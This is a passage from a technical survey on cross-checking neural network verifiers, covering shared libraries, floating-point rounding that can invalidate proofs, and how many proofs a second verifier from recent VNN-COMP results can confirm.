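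NeuralSAT has its own search, which assigns each neuron a state, active or inactive, and tests after each assignment whether a counterexample could still exist. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* describes a test with two parts. Gurobi first checks whether the linear constraints have a solution. If they do, auto_LiRPA computes bounds on the outputs and NeuralSAT checks whether these bounds allow a violation. If either part rules out a counterexample, NeuralSAT abandons that combination of states.

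NeuralSAT accepts a rejection from either component, so the two don't cross-check each other, and it is exposed to errors in both, like the portfolios described earlier. One wrong bound can also do more damage than in a simple search, because NeuralSAT records the cause of each rejection as a rule, uses the rule to skip other combinations, and keeps it when the search restarts.

Comparing the two tools can still expose some errors. NeuralSAT's developers write in its repository that implementation bugs caused unsound results in the 2023 competition, and they have since fixed those bugs. α,β-CROWN would not share a bug in NeuralSAT's search or learned rules. NeuralSAT's developers have also added bounds for exponential and reciprocal layers, so the two tools may run different bounding code on networks with those layers.

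Because of the shared library, some published agreement between verifiers is weaker evidence than it looks. The 2023 paper tested NeuralSAT on 60 new queries about image networks. α,β-CROWN proved all 60, NeuralSAT proved 58, and MN-BaB, the only other tool with results on these queries, proved 47. Only NeuralSAT, which uses the same bounding library, therefore confirmed at least 11 of α,β-CROWN's proofs. There is no sign that any of these proofs is wrong, but a bug in that library, auto_LiRPA, could have produced both tools' verdicts.

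Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, modified auto_LiRPA to spread a network's weights over two graphics processors. One of their methods gave bounds that matched the original's bit for bit. This is good evidence that the modification introduced no error, but it is no evidence that the original bounds are right, since the modified program would reproduce any bug already in auto_LiRPA.

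An engineer who uses both NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN should also record which version of auto_LiRPA each one runs. The competition reports list the same NeuralSAT commit for 2025 and 2026, while α,β-CROWN has a new repository each year. If the library versions differ, a new bug might affect only α,β-CROWN, and a recently fixed one might remain only in NeuralSAT.

### Gurobi and other solvers

Gurobi solves optimisation problems with linear constraints, including ones in which some variables must be whole numbers. A verifier can represent a ReLU's two states as 0 and 1 and use Gurobi to search for an input that breaks the condition. If Gurobi reports that the problem is infeasible, the verifier returns "holds", so an incorrect report of infeasibility leads to an incorrect "holds" verdict.

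Six of the thirteen tools use Gurobi or offer it as an option. The 2026 summary table lists it only for α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and, as an option, ACT. According to the teams' own descriptions in the same report, Bright and Vibecheck also use it, and nnenum can.

Marabou can also use Gurobi but doesn't need it. In the 2024 description, it tightens bounds by abstract interpretation and then runs its own optimisation procedure. For vision transformers, however, the competition version computed DeepPoly-style bounds and passed the remaining problem to Gurobi. Brix and colleagues report that Gurobi could return "infeasible" on queries that should have had counterexamples.

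The exact cause is unknown, but it determines which other tools are at risk. If Marabou encoded the problem incorrectly, the fault would affect only Marabou. A fault in Gurobi could affect any tool that sent it a similar problem, but few tools would send one. The transformer problems involved products of variables and the softmax function, whereas α,β-CROWN uses Gurobi's whole-number mode mainly for smaller networks.

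α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT overlap more than usual on small ReLU networks. α,β-CROWN may combine bounds from auto_LiRPA with a mixed-integer program, and Duong and colleagues added a step to NeuralSAT that tries to verify such networks directly by mixed-integer programming. Both verdicts could then depend on the Gurobi solver.

Sharing a solver is easier to avoid than sharing a bounding library. An engineer can run nnenum with GLPK, a free solver, and Marabou without Gurobi. NeuralSAT's developers say they could replace Gurobi with another solver, such as Xpress. Running one tool with two solvers would test the solver but not the rest of the tool.

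### Star sets, MATLAB and common authors

NNV and nnenum have separate code in different languages, but both represent sets of values as star sets. Their competition descriptions cite the same papers for the basic method and for its extension to images. They also share a developer, Stanley Bak, who wrote nnenum and co-wrote NNV's 2020 tool paper. That year he also wrote a paper with two members of the NNV group on a faster form of the analysis.

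An error in the published star-set method, or a misunderstanding shared by the developers, could therefore affect both NNV and nnenum. A mistake in NNV's MATLAB code would probably not appear in nnenum. Shared developers are weaker evidence of a shared error than shared code is, but they matter when a file format is ambiguous, because people who work together tend to interpret it the same way.

NNV and CORA come from different groups and use different main methods, but both run in MATLAB. If MATLAB multiplied two matrices incorrectly, both could be wrong. This is less worrying than a shared bounding library, since people use MATLAB's basic operations for many other purposes and would probably notice an error. The two tools also run partly different routines, because NNV computes its proofs on CPUs and uses a GPU only for its probabilistic mode, while CORA propagates batches of sets on a GPU.

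Many other developers have worked together. CORA's Tobias Ladner wrote *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* with members of Marabou's team. David Shriver, who developed Agate, has written a paper with NeuralSAT's developers. The organisers of the 2026 competition include members of the CORA, nnenum, NNV, NeuralSAT and Marabou teams.

Two groups have each written a second verifier. Vanderbilt's n2v reimplements NNV's approach in Python with PyTorch and a different linear-programming solver, HiGHS. Stony Brook's Vibecheck combines star sets and zonotopes with bound propagation in the style of α-CROWN. Comparing n2v with NNV could expose ordinary programming errors, but the same people chose how both tools interpret operations. Claude Code wrote Vibecheck, and a language model that has learned from the public code of older verifiers could repeat some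 of their mistakes in a new codebase.

### ONNX Runtime as component and judge

The competition uses ONNX Runtime to check counterexamples, and nnenum uses it for part of the computation in its proofs. A linear layer transforms a star set's centre and each of its directions separately, so a program that runs networks can do this part of the set computation. nnenum's developers say it can handle any linear layer that ONNX Runtime supports.

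A bug in ONNX Runtime could therefore lead the judge to settle a dispute wrongly. If ONNX Runtime computed some type of linear layer incorrectly, nnenum might return "holds" for the function that ONNX Runtime computes, while another verifier analysed the layer correctly and found a real counterexample. The judge would replay the counterexample with ONNX Runtime, which would repeat the error and show no violation, so the judge would reject the counterexample and nnenum's "holds" would stand.

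The overlap can be an advantage for a product that runs on ONNX Runtime, because nnenum then analyses something closer to the deployed program. The engineer wants to know how that program behaves, including any errors in how it computes a layer.

### Are the best verifiers becoming more alike?

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* observes that the best tools seem to be converging on linear bound propagation on graphics processors, combined with branch and bound. Ladner and colleagues repeat this observation for 2026.

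Four of the eight teams chose a machine with a graphics processor in 2024, and ten of thirteen did in 2026. PyRAT moved from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor between 2025 and 2026. nnenum has added linear bounds similar to CROWN's to its star sets. Vibecheck, which came second, combines several methods, including optimised linear bounds and branch and bound on a graphics processor.

The scoring rules encourage this because an unusual method earns no extra points and developers have good reason to adopt whatever settles most queries. Marabou came third in 2024 without a graphics processor, but it does not appear in the results of the next two rounds. In 2026, the highest-placed tool run on a machine without a graphics processor, apart from SuperSimple, was nnenum, which finished eleventh.

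As verifiers converge on similar strengths, they settle more of the same queries, so a second verifier can confirm more proofs. But in Littlewood and Miller's model, methods that find the same queries difficult are also more likely to err together. This risk depends on whether tools converge by copying ideas or by adopting code. Bright implements techniques from the CROWN family in JAX, a different tensor library from PyTorch, so a programming error in auto_LiRPA would not necessarily appear in Bright. SuperSimple calls auto_LiRPA directly and would inherit the error.

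### One front end for several verifiers

Some front-end programs translate one description of a query into input for several verifiers. This makes a cross-check much easier, because the engineer doesn't have to learn every tool's interface or prepare the query several times. It also removes a source of false alarms, since two hand-written versions of a query may differ by accident. But if the translation is wrong, every verifier that relies on it checks the wrong query.

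DNNV, a framework that David Shriver helped develop, was built for this purpose. Vehicle's *Verifier Backends* marks nine verifiers as supported by DNNV, but only Marabou and nnenum are among the seven in the tables above. The installation instructions in DNNV's *Deep Neural Network Verification* require a Python version older than 3.10, so DNNV may be hard to combine with current tools.

CAISAR, a platform from CEA List, also passes one specification to several verifiers. CEA List develops PyRAT too, so cross-checking PyRAT through CAISAR would rely on the same institute for the translation and one of the proofs.

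Vehicle is a language for stating what a network should do. Its developers list Marabou as the only supported verifier, so Vehicle can't yet run a cross-check by itself. They rejected α,β-CROWN in April 2023 because it had limited compatibility and no numbered releases. Their list of possible additions includes auto_LiRPA, nnenum and NNV.

Since release R2026a, MATLAB has offered an interface that runs the original α,β-CROWN code. MathWorks' example *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* uses it to check whether a collision-avoidance network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. The result agrees with an earlier verification in MATLAB.

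The example shows how much preparation can come before the proof:

1. MATLAB imports the networks from ONNX and stores them in its own format.
2. A helper function supplies the limits of the input region and the correct advisory.
3. The script rescales the network's weights and the region to match the competition's version.
4. MATLAB exports the rescaled network to a new ONNX file for α,β-CROWN.

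ACAS Xu networks recommend the advisory with the lowest score, so MATLAB also multiplies the scores by −1 during preparation, which gives the recommended advisory the highest score. The script has to change one of α,β-CROWN's settings from "max" to "min" to match.

An error in any of these steps could go unnoticed because the verifiers might still agree. To rescale a distance, for example, the script subtracts 19,791.091 and divides by 60,261, so 50,000 feet becomes about 0.50. If a front end omitted the subtraction, it would pass on 0.83, which corresponds to about 69,800 feet. Two verifiers using that front end could then correctly prove that the advice is right for aircraft much farther away than the engineer intended, and both would miss a failure at 50,000 feet.

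Even MathWorks' comparison may be less independent than it seems. If both verifications start from the same stored network and helper function, their agreement doesn't show that the network or the function is correct. MATLAB also has its own function that offers CROWN and α-CROWN, so the two verifications may use related algorithms.

An engineer can partly check a front end by running the original and translated networks on the same inputs and comparing the scores. This can expose an error in the translated network, but not a wrong input region or output condition. To check those, a second person could write the second verifier's query from the original requirement, without using the front end.

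### Which pairs share the least?

The table ranks seven pairs by their known overlap, from least to most. Shared code written specifically for verification counts as the greatest risk, followed by shared algorithms and authors. Shared general-purpose software and broad ideas count for less. The ranking is a judgement based on published components, because nobody has measured how often most of these pairs err together.

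| Rank | Pair | Known overlap | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN and NNV | the general idea of bounding and splitting | method, language, tensor library, counterexample search, developers |
| 2 | α,β-CROWN and CORA | bounding and splitting on a graphics processor | method, language, tensor library, developers |
| 3 | α,β-CROWN and PyRAT | Python; branch and bound over ReLUs on a graphics processor | bounding method and code, developers |
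| 4 | α,β-CROWN and Marabou | CROWN or DeepPoly bounds; optionally Gurobi | search method, bounding code, developers |
| 5 | NNV and CORA | MATLAB; zonotopes | main method, bounding code, developers |
| 6 | NNV and nnenum | star-set algorithm; an author | language, bounding code |
| 7 | α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT | auto_LiRPA, PyTorch, Gurobi, PGD | search method, developers |

α,β-CROWN and NNV, with NNV's probabilistic mode switched off, rank first as a pair because no component appears in both tools' descriptions and NNV looks for counterexamples by sampling rather than with PGD. CORA is almost as different from α,β-CROWN, but its approach is closer to the one the leading tools are converging on.

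PyRAT ranks below CORA partly because less is known about it. Its source code is closed, and its description omits its tensor library and network reader. If PyRAT used PyTorch and the same ONNX converter as α,β-CROWN, the pairing of those two would rank several places lower. Marabou would move up if the engineer ran it without Gurobi, although the shared style of bounds would remain.

As a pair for cross-checking, NNV and nnenum rank below NNV and CORA, even though only the second pair shares a programming platform, MATLAB. NNV and nnenum share the star-set method, and only a small group of people is likely to notice a mistake in it, including some who worked on both tools. An error in MATLAB's arithmetic would affect many users besides verifier developers, so someone is more likely to notice it.

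α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT come last because the shared part computes the bounds on which their proofs rest. They are also the only pair in the table known to have confirmed each other's false proofs.

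## Which errors remain when verifiers share no code?

α,β-CROWN and NNV have no known component in common, but both analyse a network that computes with exact real numbers. The deployed network rounds the result of almost every operation. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, notes that Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum and CORA rest on the same assumption. If rounding changes the network's answer somewhere in the region, all six tools could return "holds" without a bug in any of them. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, θ would be close to 1 on such a query, so adding more verifiers of this kind would hardly reduce the risk.

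### A sum that depends on its order

The order of a sum can change its result in 64-bit arithmetic, just as it did in the earlier single-precision example. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, so computers normally round 2⁵³ + 1 down to 2⁵³, about nine quadrillion. Adding 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³ can therefore give two results:

- (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ = 0
- (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 0 + 1 = 1

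Suppose class A's score is the sum of 1 and two large numbers that cancel, so its exact value is 1, and class B always scores 0.5. A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by computing an interval, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up at every step. If it cancels the large numbers before adding the 1, no step needs rounding and the interval is [1, 1], so the verifier correctly proves that A wins in exact arithmetic. But a device that adds the 1 to a large number first loses the 1 to rounding, computes a score of 0 for A, and picks B.

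A second verifier would expose the problem only by luck. If it added the 1 early, it would get the interval [0, 2] and return "unknown", leaving the proof unconfirmed. If it cancelled the large numbers early, it would also return "holds", even if it shared no code with the first.

Networks seldom contain numbers this large, but they usually compute in single precision, which has only 24 significant binary digits. The resulting rounding errors were large enough that some counterexamples in the 2025 competition worked on only one machine.

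### False proofs from a complete verifier

Jia and Rinard (2020) first showed, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, that rounding can make a complete verifier return false proofs. They tested MIPVerify on two small networks that classified handwritten digits from MNIST and photographs from CIFAR-10. MIPVerify turns a query into an optimisation problem with whole-number variables and passes it to Gurobi.

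For each network, Jia and Rinard took 32 images that MIPVerify had proved robust and darkened each one until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. They then searched the region covered by each proof for an input that PyTorch, the library that ran the networks, would classify differently. They tested five PyTorch methods of computing a convolution, two on ordinary processors and three on graphics processors, for a total of 320 cases. They found a counterexample to MIPVerify's proof in 82 of these cases, including 32 that used Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors.

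Jia and Rinard also ran CROWN, the bound-propagation method without branch and bound, on the digit images. It proved 29 of the 32 original images robust but none of the darkened ones, so it would not have confirmed any of MIPVerify's false proofs for digits. CROWN's bounds are loose, so a query that it can prove usually has a margin much larger than the rounding errors. α,β-CROWN splits queries until the bounds are tight, which removes much of this accidental protection. CROWN also returned a false proof for a network that Jia and Rinard had designed to make it fail, and they found counterexamples on all five implementations.

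In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) designed networks to mislead MIPVerify. In these networks, large numbers cancel and leave a small signal that determines the class. The solver loses this signal to rounding, so MIPVerify misses the inputs that belong to the other class. They tried 8,500 settings, each with a counterexample, and ran MIPVerify with three separately developed solvers (Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK). MIPVerify returned "holds" every time. All three solvers made the same rounding error, so switching between them did not expose it, although switching can expose a bug in a single solver.

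The networks in this test had suspiciously large weights. When Zombori and colleagues disguised the weights, MIPVerify still gave wrong verdicts on nearly all the networks with all three solvers. They also hid such a network inside a digit classifier. The combined network passed verification just as the original classifier did, but a small mark on the image could make it behave as an attacker had chosen.

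MIPVerify's "holds" verdicts in this experiment were false even for a network run in exact arithmetic, because the error occurred in the verifier's own calculation. Rounding outward at every step of that calculation would have prevented these false verdicts. It would not have helped with the three-number sum, where the verifier calculates correctly but the device rounds.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

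Two members of the same group returned to the problem with a new co-author. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two properties:

- A verifier has **theoretical soundness** if its bounds always contain the output of the exact network, even though the verifier itself computes in floating point.
- A verifier has **practical soundness** if its bounds always contain the output that the deployed network computes, in an environment where the order of operations may vary unpredictably.

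The interval [1, 1] in the example is theoretically sound but not practically sound, because the device can compute 0. Szász and colleagues prove that the methods verifiers currently use to achieve theoretical soundness, such as interval analysis and its variants, don't guarantee practical soundness.

They also tested several well-known verification methods on networks designed to behave differently in different environments. Changing the order or precision of the floating-point operations was enough to trigger the hidden behaviour, and all the methods were vulnerable.

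This attack is harder to notice than the one from 2021 because the computer triggers it, rather than a mark on the input. Suppose an engineer tests a network on a workstation, but the product uses a different processor. Two verifiers could return "holds" and every workstation test could pass, yet the network could misbehave in the product. Replaying inputs would expose the problem only if the engineer replayed them in the product's environment.

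### Networks that nobody has tampered with

These attacks don't show how often rounding invalidates proofs about ordinary networks. Murray provides some evidence, using Lipschitz certification. This method calculates L, the most that the margin between two classes can change per unit of distance in the input. If the margin at the original input is larger than L × ε, no input within distance ε can change the class.

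Murray tested a certifier that computes with exact fractions and whose code has a machine-checked proof of correctness. This rules out ordinary bugs and rounding errors in the certifier, leaving the network's own rounding as the only source of error.

On three ordinary image networks, Murray found false certificates only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the distances people normally use for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, an attack on every certified test image found no counterexample.

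Murray then altered the networks so that their rounding errors grew about a million times while their behaviour in exact arithmetic hardly changed. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. But 24 of those certified images now had a counterexample within the normal distance. Counterexamples also refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) for the altered clothing classifier and 370 (7.9%) for the altered CIFAR-10 network. The attack can miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher.

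An engineer who trained the network therefore has less reason to worry about rounding than one who received it from an untrusted supplier. Queries that barely hold or barely fail are risky even for ordinary networks, as Jia and Rinard's darkened images show, and a complete verifier can prove such queries.

### Can a verifier account for the deployed arithmetic?

Some developers say that their tools already handle rounding. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes PyRAT as maintaining floating-point soundness. Lemesle and colleagues explain that PyRAT rounds pessimistically at each operation, so that its range contains the exact real-number result. This is theoretical soundness, and the 2025 proof by Szász and colleagues shows why it isn't enough for a deployed network.

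PyRAT's sound mode runs only on CPUs, and users can turn it off to save time. According to the competition description, PyRAT uses a GPU for larger ReLU networks, so those verdicts may lack even theoretical soundness. An engineer who cross-checks with PyRAT should record which mode produced each verdict.

**Quantized networks** restrict weights and intermediate values to a limited set of numbers. Jia and Rinard suggest choosing these numbers so that rounding can remove any error. For example, if every correct sum is a multiple of 0.01 and the computed sum is off by less than 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.01 recovers the correct sum. The order of addition then no longer affects the result, so the 2025 attack has nothing to exploit. This works only if the engineer verifies the quantized network itself, since a proof about the original network doesn't apply to it. Jia and Rinard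 noted that researchers had done relatively little work on training and verifying robust quantized networks.

A verifier for ordinary software can check the deployed program by analysing the C code that runs the network, including its number types and order of operations. ONNX files don't contain enough detail for this. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an error that only this approach would reveal. The SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in single precision its value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

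Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 C programs with known answers, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave correct answers for 11% of the programs, incorrect answers for 3%, and no answer for the rest. Most of the errors were false alarms, but PeSCo wrongly declared ten programs safe, all of them C versions of networks built from logic puzzles, like those in the SAT ReLU benchmark. ESBMC, which the researchers develop, made no errors but settled only 162 programs. CBMC settled 80 of the 296 programs based on reinforcement-learning benchmarks from VNN-COMP, and the other seven tools settled none of them.

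The 2025 paper doesn't refute this approach, because the verifier analyses the same rounded operations the device performs. The proof is valid only if the compiler and processor preserve those operations, which is harder to ensure on a graphics processor. The paper also argues that practical soundness takes far more computation, and the low success rates of the software verifiers are consistent with that.

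A verifier can calculate how far rounding could move the result in any order of operations, instead of modelling one particular order. In the three-number sum, each number goes through at most two additions, and each addition introduces an error of at most one part in 2⁵³. The absolute values add up to just over 2⁵⁴, so the total error is at most about 4. The resulting interval, about −3 to 5, contains both 0 and 1. Since B scores 0.5, the verdict is "unknown", which is correct if the order isn't known.

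Murray applies this idea to whole networks. If D is the largest possible deviation from exact arithmetic after one layer, the limit after the next layer is αD + β. Here α is the most that the layer can amplify an existing deviation, and β is the new error from its own rounding. The argument for a certificate then takes three steps:

1. The computed margin at any other input in the region is at least the exact margin there, minus a limit E₁ on the rounding error in the region.
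2. The exact margin there is at least the exact margin at the original input, minus L × ε.
3. The exact margin at the original input is at least the computed margin, minus a limit E₂ on the rounding error at that input.

The class can't change if the computed margin is larger than L × ε + E₁ + E₂. The certifier rejected every false certificate Murray had found, and it certified no images for the altered networks at the normal distances.

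Because of the extra terms, it also certifies fewer robust inputs. The table gives the share of test inputs certified in single precision. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision and used the measured differences to tighten the limits.

| Network | Ignoring rounding | Worst-case limits | Limits tightened by measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
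| Fashion MNIST clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS particle data | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |

Accounting for rounding only slightly reduces the number of images the method certifies, except on CIFAR-10, where the inputs are large compared with the distance being certified. In 16-bit arithmetic, where rounding errors are much larger, the method certifies nothing. ERAN, an older verifier, also accounts for rounding in the network, but in Murray's comparison its single-precision mode verified at most 0.02% of test images on four of the five networks.

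In their 2025 paper, Szász and colleagues write that every state-of-the-art verifier they know of fails to guarantee the safety of deployed networks, while Murray describes ERAN and a few others as sound for floating-point execution. The two statements are compatible if Murray means execution with a known number format and standard rounding rules, and Szász and colleagues mean whatever environment the network runs in. Murray's own method covers every order of addition but assumes that the format is known. It excludes operations fused by hardware, processor-specific code and low-precision accelerators, and Murray cites the 2025 paper's attack as a reason to study them. The method therefore addresses only the part of the attack that depends on the order of addition.

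It is also of limited use as a second verifier for today's benchmarks. It measures distance over all pixels together, whereas most queries let every pixel change by up to ε. For a digit image with 784 pixels, a certificate at distance 0.3 covers changes of only about 0.0107 per pixel when every pixel changes. Jia and Rinard's digit query allowed changes of 0.1, which would require a certificate at distance 2.8.

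The stricter query suggested earlier for settling rounding disputes, which adds a safety margin to the scores, also needs a proven limit of this kind. Jia and Rinard warn against guessing a small margin, for example by verifying robustness to a change of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because some networks amplify rounding errors far beyond that margin. Differences measured on a few test machines don't provide a guarantee either.

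### When the query itself is wrong

Two correct verifiers will also agree on a wrong answer if the engineer gives them the wrong condition to check, such as one that names the wrong class. Jia and Rinard check whether the network keeps its own prediction throughout the region, while Zombori and colleagues check whether it keeps predicting the true class. If the network misclassifies the original image, the first condition can still hold, and a cross-check would then confirm only that the network predicts the same wrong class throughout the region.

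On some tasks, it is common for a network to be certified robust on inputs it misclassifies. In Murray's exact-arithmetic results for HIGGS, 82.88% of test inputs were certified robust, but only 62.69% were both robust and correctly classified. About 20% of test inputs therefore had valid certificates for the wrong class.

Preprocessing can make the region wrong, as in the earlier example of a front end that rescales a distance incorrectly. If a product divides pixel values by 0.25 before passing them to the network, an engineer who copies the allowed pixel change into the query without rescaling it gets a region only a quarter as wide as intended. The network file can also be out of date, for example if the developers exported it before the last round of training or before quantizing the network.

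Roy and colleagues set out exact definitions for VNN-LIB 2.0 that should help tools interpret a query the same way, but these definitions can't be used to detect a well-formed query that specifies the wrong region or class.

For some networks, the engineer can check the condition against a separate specification. The ACAS Xu networks replace a large table of recommended manoeuvres, so Lemesle and colleagues describe a query that requires the network's advice to agree with the table. No such table exists for photographs, but the engineer can run a few pictures through the product, record the numbers that reach the network, and check that they match the centres of the regions in the queries. Repeating this with the largest change the requirement allows shows whether the regions are wide enough.

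## How many verdicts can a second verifier confirm?

The errors discussed so far can go undetected even when both verifiers reach a verdict on a query. On many queries, only one verifier does, so its proof remains unconfirmed. A cross-check's usefulness therefore depends on how many queries both verifiers can prove and on what the engineer does about the rest.

### The overlap in the 2025 competition

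On the regular track of VNN-COMP 2025, α,β-CROWN had 1,493 accepted "holds" verdicts, more than any other tool. PyRAT had 1,074, so it could confirm at most 72% of α,β-CROWN's. The share would be lower if some of PyRAT's proofs were for queries that α,β-CROWN left unanswered.

The results for individual benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* narrow the range. α,β-CROWN answered every query on ten of the sixteen benchmarks, so it also proved every query that another tool proved there, unless the two tools contradict each other. On safeNLP, for example, α,β-CROWN proved 433 queries, including all 331 that PyRAT proved. The overlap is less certain where α,β-CROWN left queries unanswered. On one image benchmark, it proved 22 queries and left 27 unanswered, so the 20 that PyRAT proved could all be among the 22 or all among the 27.

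The table adds up these limits, leaving out verdicts that a counterexample contradicted.

| Second verifier | Accepted "holds" | Share of 1,493 | Proofs in common with α,β-CROWN | Share of α,β-CROWN's proofs confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 93% | 1,146 to 1,370 | 77% to 92% |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 72% | 907 to 1,071 | 61% to 72% |
| CORA | 926 | 62% | 873 to 908 | 58% to 61% |
| nnenum | 810 | 54% | 789 to 810 | 53% to 54% |
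| NNV | 747 | 50% | 637 to 657 | 43% to 44% |

The lower limits assume no overlap on two benchmarks, TinyImageNet and TLLVerifyBench, so the true figures for NeuralSAT and PyRAT are probably well above them. The organisers publish every tool's answer to every query, so anyone who needs the exact overlap can match those files row by row.

The totals combine benchmarks with very different results. On ACAS Xu, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and nnenum each proved all 139 queries that α,β-CROWN proved. On a benchmark of networks used inside databases and video-streaming systems, α,β-CROWN proved 194 queries, NeuralSAT 120, PyRAT 40 and NNV 17. One benchmark, safeNLP, supplied 29% of all α,β-CROWN's proofs. The competition's average could therefore be much too high or too low for a given product, so engineers should measure the overlap on networks like the one they use.

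### "Holds" verdicts that confirm nothing

SobolBox's "holds" verdicts are estimates, so they can't count as second proofs. It had 1,122 of them accepted in 2025, which would otherwise put it above PyRAT in the table.

NNV's verdicts need more careful interpretation because it has both exact methods and a mode that gives only probabilistic guarantees. On CIFAR-100, NNV returned "holds" on all 100 queries that α,β-CROWN proved, on all 71 that α,β-CROWN couldn't settle, and on 19 of the 29 that α,β-CROWN reported as violated.

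These verdicts probably came from the probabilistic mode, and they are weak evidence whatever their source. If the 29 reported violations are real, NNV returned "holds" on 66% of the violated queries and on 100% of the others. A "holds" from NNV therefore raises the odds that a query holds by a factor of only about 1.5. If CIFAR-100 is excluded, NNV could confirm 36% to 37% of α,β-CROWN's proofs.

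A high confirmation rate does not by itself show that the second verifier is reliable, because a program that always printed "holds" would confirm every proof. Before counting a tool's confirmations, the engineer should check which mode produced them and how the tool behaves on queries with known counterexamples.

### Coverage against independence

In the 2025 figures, NeuralSAT could confirm the most proofs, but it computes its bounds with the same library as α,β-CROWN. An engineer who chose PyRAT instead to avoid the shared library would have had 308 fewer proofs to use as confirmation. NNV, which shares the least with α,β-CROWN, could confirm the fewest.

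The choice was easier in 2026. Ladner and colleagues list 1,982 accepted "holds" verdicts for α,β-CROWN on a larger set of benchmarks.

| Second verifier, 2026 | Accepted "holds" | Most it could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 98% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 83% |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 80% |
| NNV | 1,028 | 52% |
| Bright | 1,026 | 52% |
| CORA | 878 | 44% |
| nnenum | 683 | 34% |

PyRAT is now only 53 proofs behind NeuralSAT. Vibecheck could confirm nearly all the verdicts, and its description doesn't mention the bounding library auto_LiRPA. If its code is separate, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck offer far more coverage than the older pairs without sharing a bounding library. However, the two use similar bounding methods and a language model wrote Vibecheck, so an engineer would want to inspect the code before relying on that separation. The figures for CORA and nnenum are low partly because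 each has results on only 13 benchmarks.

Coverage also falls as queries get harder. For one new benchmark in 2026, the proposers ran α,β-CROWN on thousands of image queries and picked 60, including 18 that had taken it between 100 and 1,000 seconds and 18 that it hadn't finished in 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN proved 27 of the 60, Vibecheck 22, NeuralSAT 16 and PyRAT 6. PyRAT could therefore confirm at most 22% of α,β-CROWN's proofs here, compared with 100% on ACAS Xu. A second verifier is least likely to confirm long, complicated proofs, which most need checking because they exercise more of the first verifier's code.

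### Tools with different strengths

Competition results come from tools that their developers have tuned for the benchmarks. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, a doctoral thesis from Leiden University, König (2025) tested verifiers on their default settings, as a user might run them. The tests covered 79 image networks, 41 for MNIST digits and 38 for CIFAR-10 photographs, with 100 images each. König ran five verifiers on CPUs and three on GPUs, with a limit of one hour per query. In the main experiment, every pixel could change by up to 0.012, or about three of the 255 brightness steps.

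Between them, the three graphics-processor tools proved 2,180 of the 2,500 queries on MNIST networks that use ReLUs, but only 895 were proved by all three. The five other tools proved 1,744 between them, and only 4 were proved by all five.

These figures make confirmation look harder than it is, because the weakest tool limits how many queries all five prove, and a cross-check needs only two good tools. One of the five, an early branch-and-bound program, proved only 161 queries. Another, Neurify, rejected many networks because it didn't support their input shape. VeriNet proved 1,675 queries and nnenum proved 1,686. The whole group together proved only 1,744, so these two must share at least 1,617 proofs. By the same reasoning, α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB share at least 1,988 proofs, or 93% of α,β-CROWN's 2,143.

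There were far fewer proofs to confirm for the CIFAR-10 networks. Most of those queries had counterexamples, and the GPU-based tools together proved only 102. BaDNB proved 86 and α,β-CROWN proved 61, so between 45 and 61 queries have proofs from both. All these counts are approximate because König recorded a settled query as "holds" whenever the tool returned no counterexample.

For some kinds of network, few verifiers can give a second verdict. On 600 MNIST queries about networks with the tanh activation function, VeriNet proved 527 and α,β-CROWN proved 291, while MN-BaB returned an error every time. The other two verifiers therefore could not confirm at least 236 of VeriNet's proofs.

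König concludes that verifiers complement each other, since each settles queries that others can't, and recommends combining them in portfolios. For a cross-check, the same finding is bad news. The number of queries that at least one of two tools settles is

(settled by A) + (settled by B) − (settled by both).

If the number of queries each verifier settles alone stays the same, each extra query that the portfolio settles is one fewer that the cross-check can confirm. Given an hour, Neurify settled 915 CIFAR-10 queries and VeriNet settled 841. Running both for half an hour each settled 963. The two tools can therefore have had at most 793 settled queries in common (915 + 841 − 963). Most of these were violations, which don't need a second verifier, but the same calculation applies to proofs.

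Conversely, a tool that adds little to a portfolio can still be useful for cross-checking. König reanalysed the 2022 competition and found that α,β-CROWN dominated the other GPU-based tools. On fully connected networks, it settled 448 queries to MN-BaB's 433. MN-BaB would have added almost nothing to a portfolio there, but it could have confirmed up to 97% of α,β-CROWN's answers. A tool's contribution to a portfolio is therefore a poor guide to its value in a cross-check.

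### Getting an answer from the second verifier

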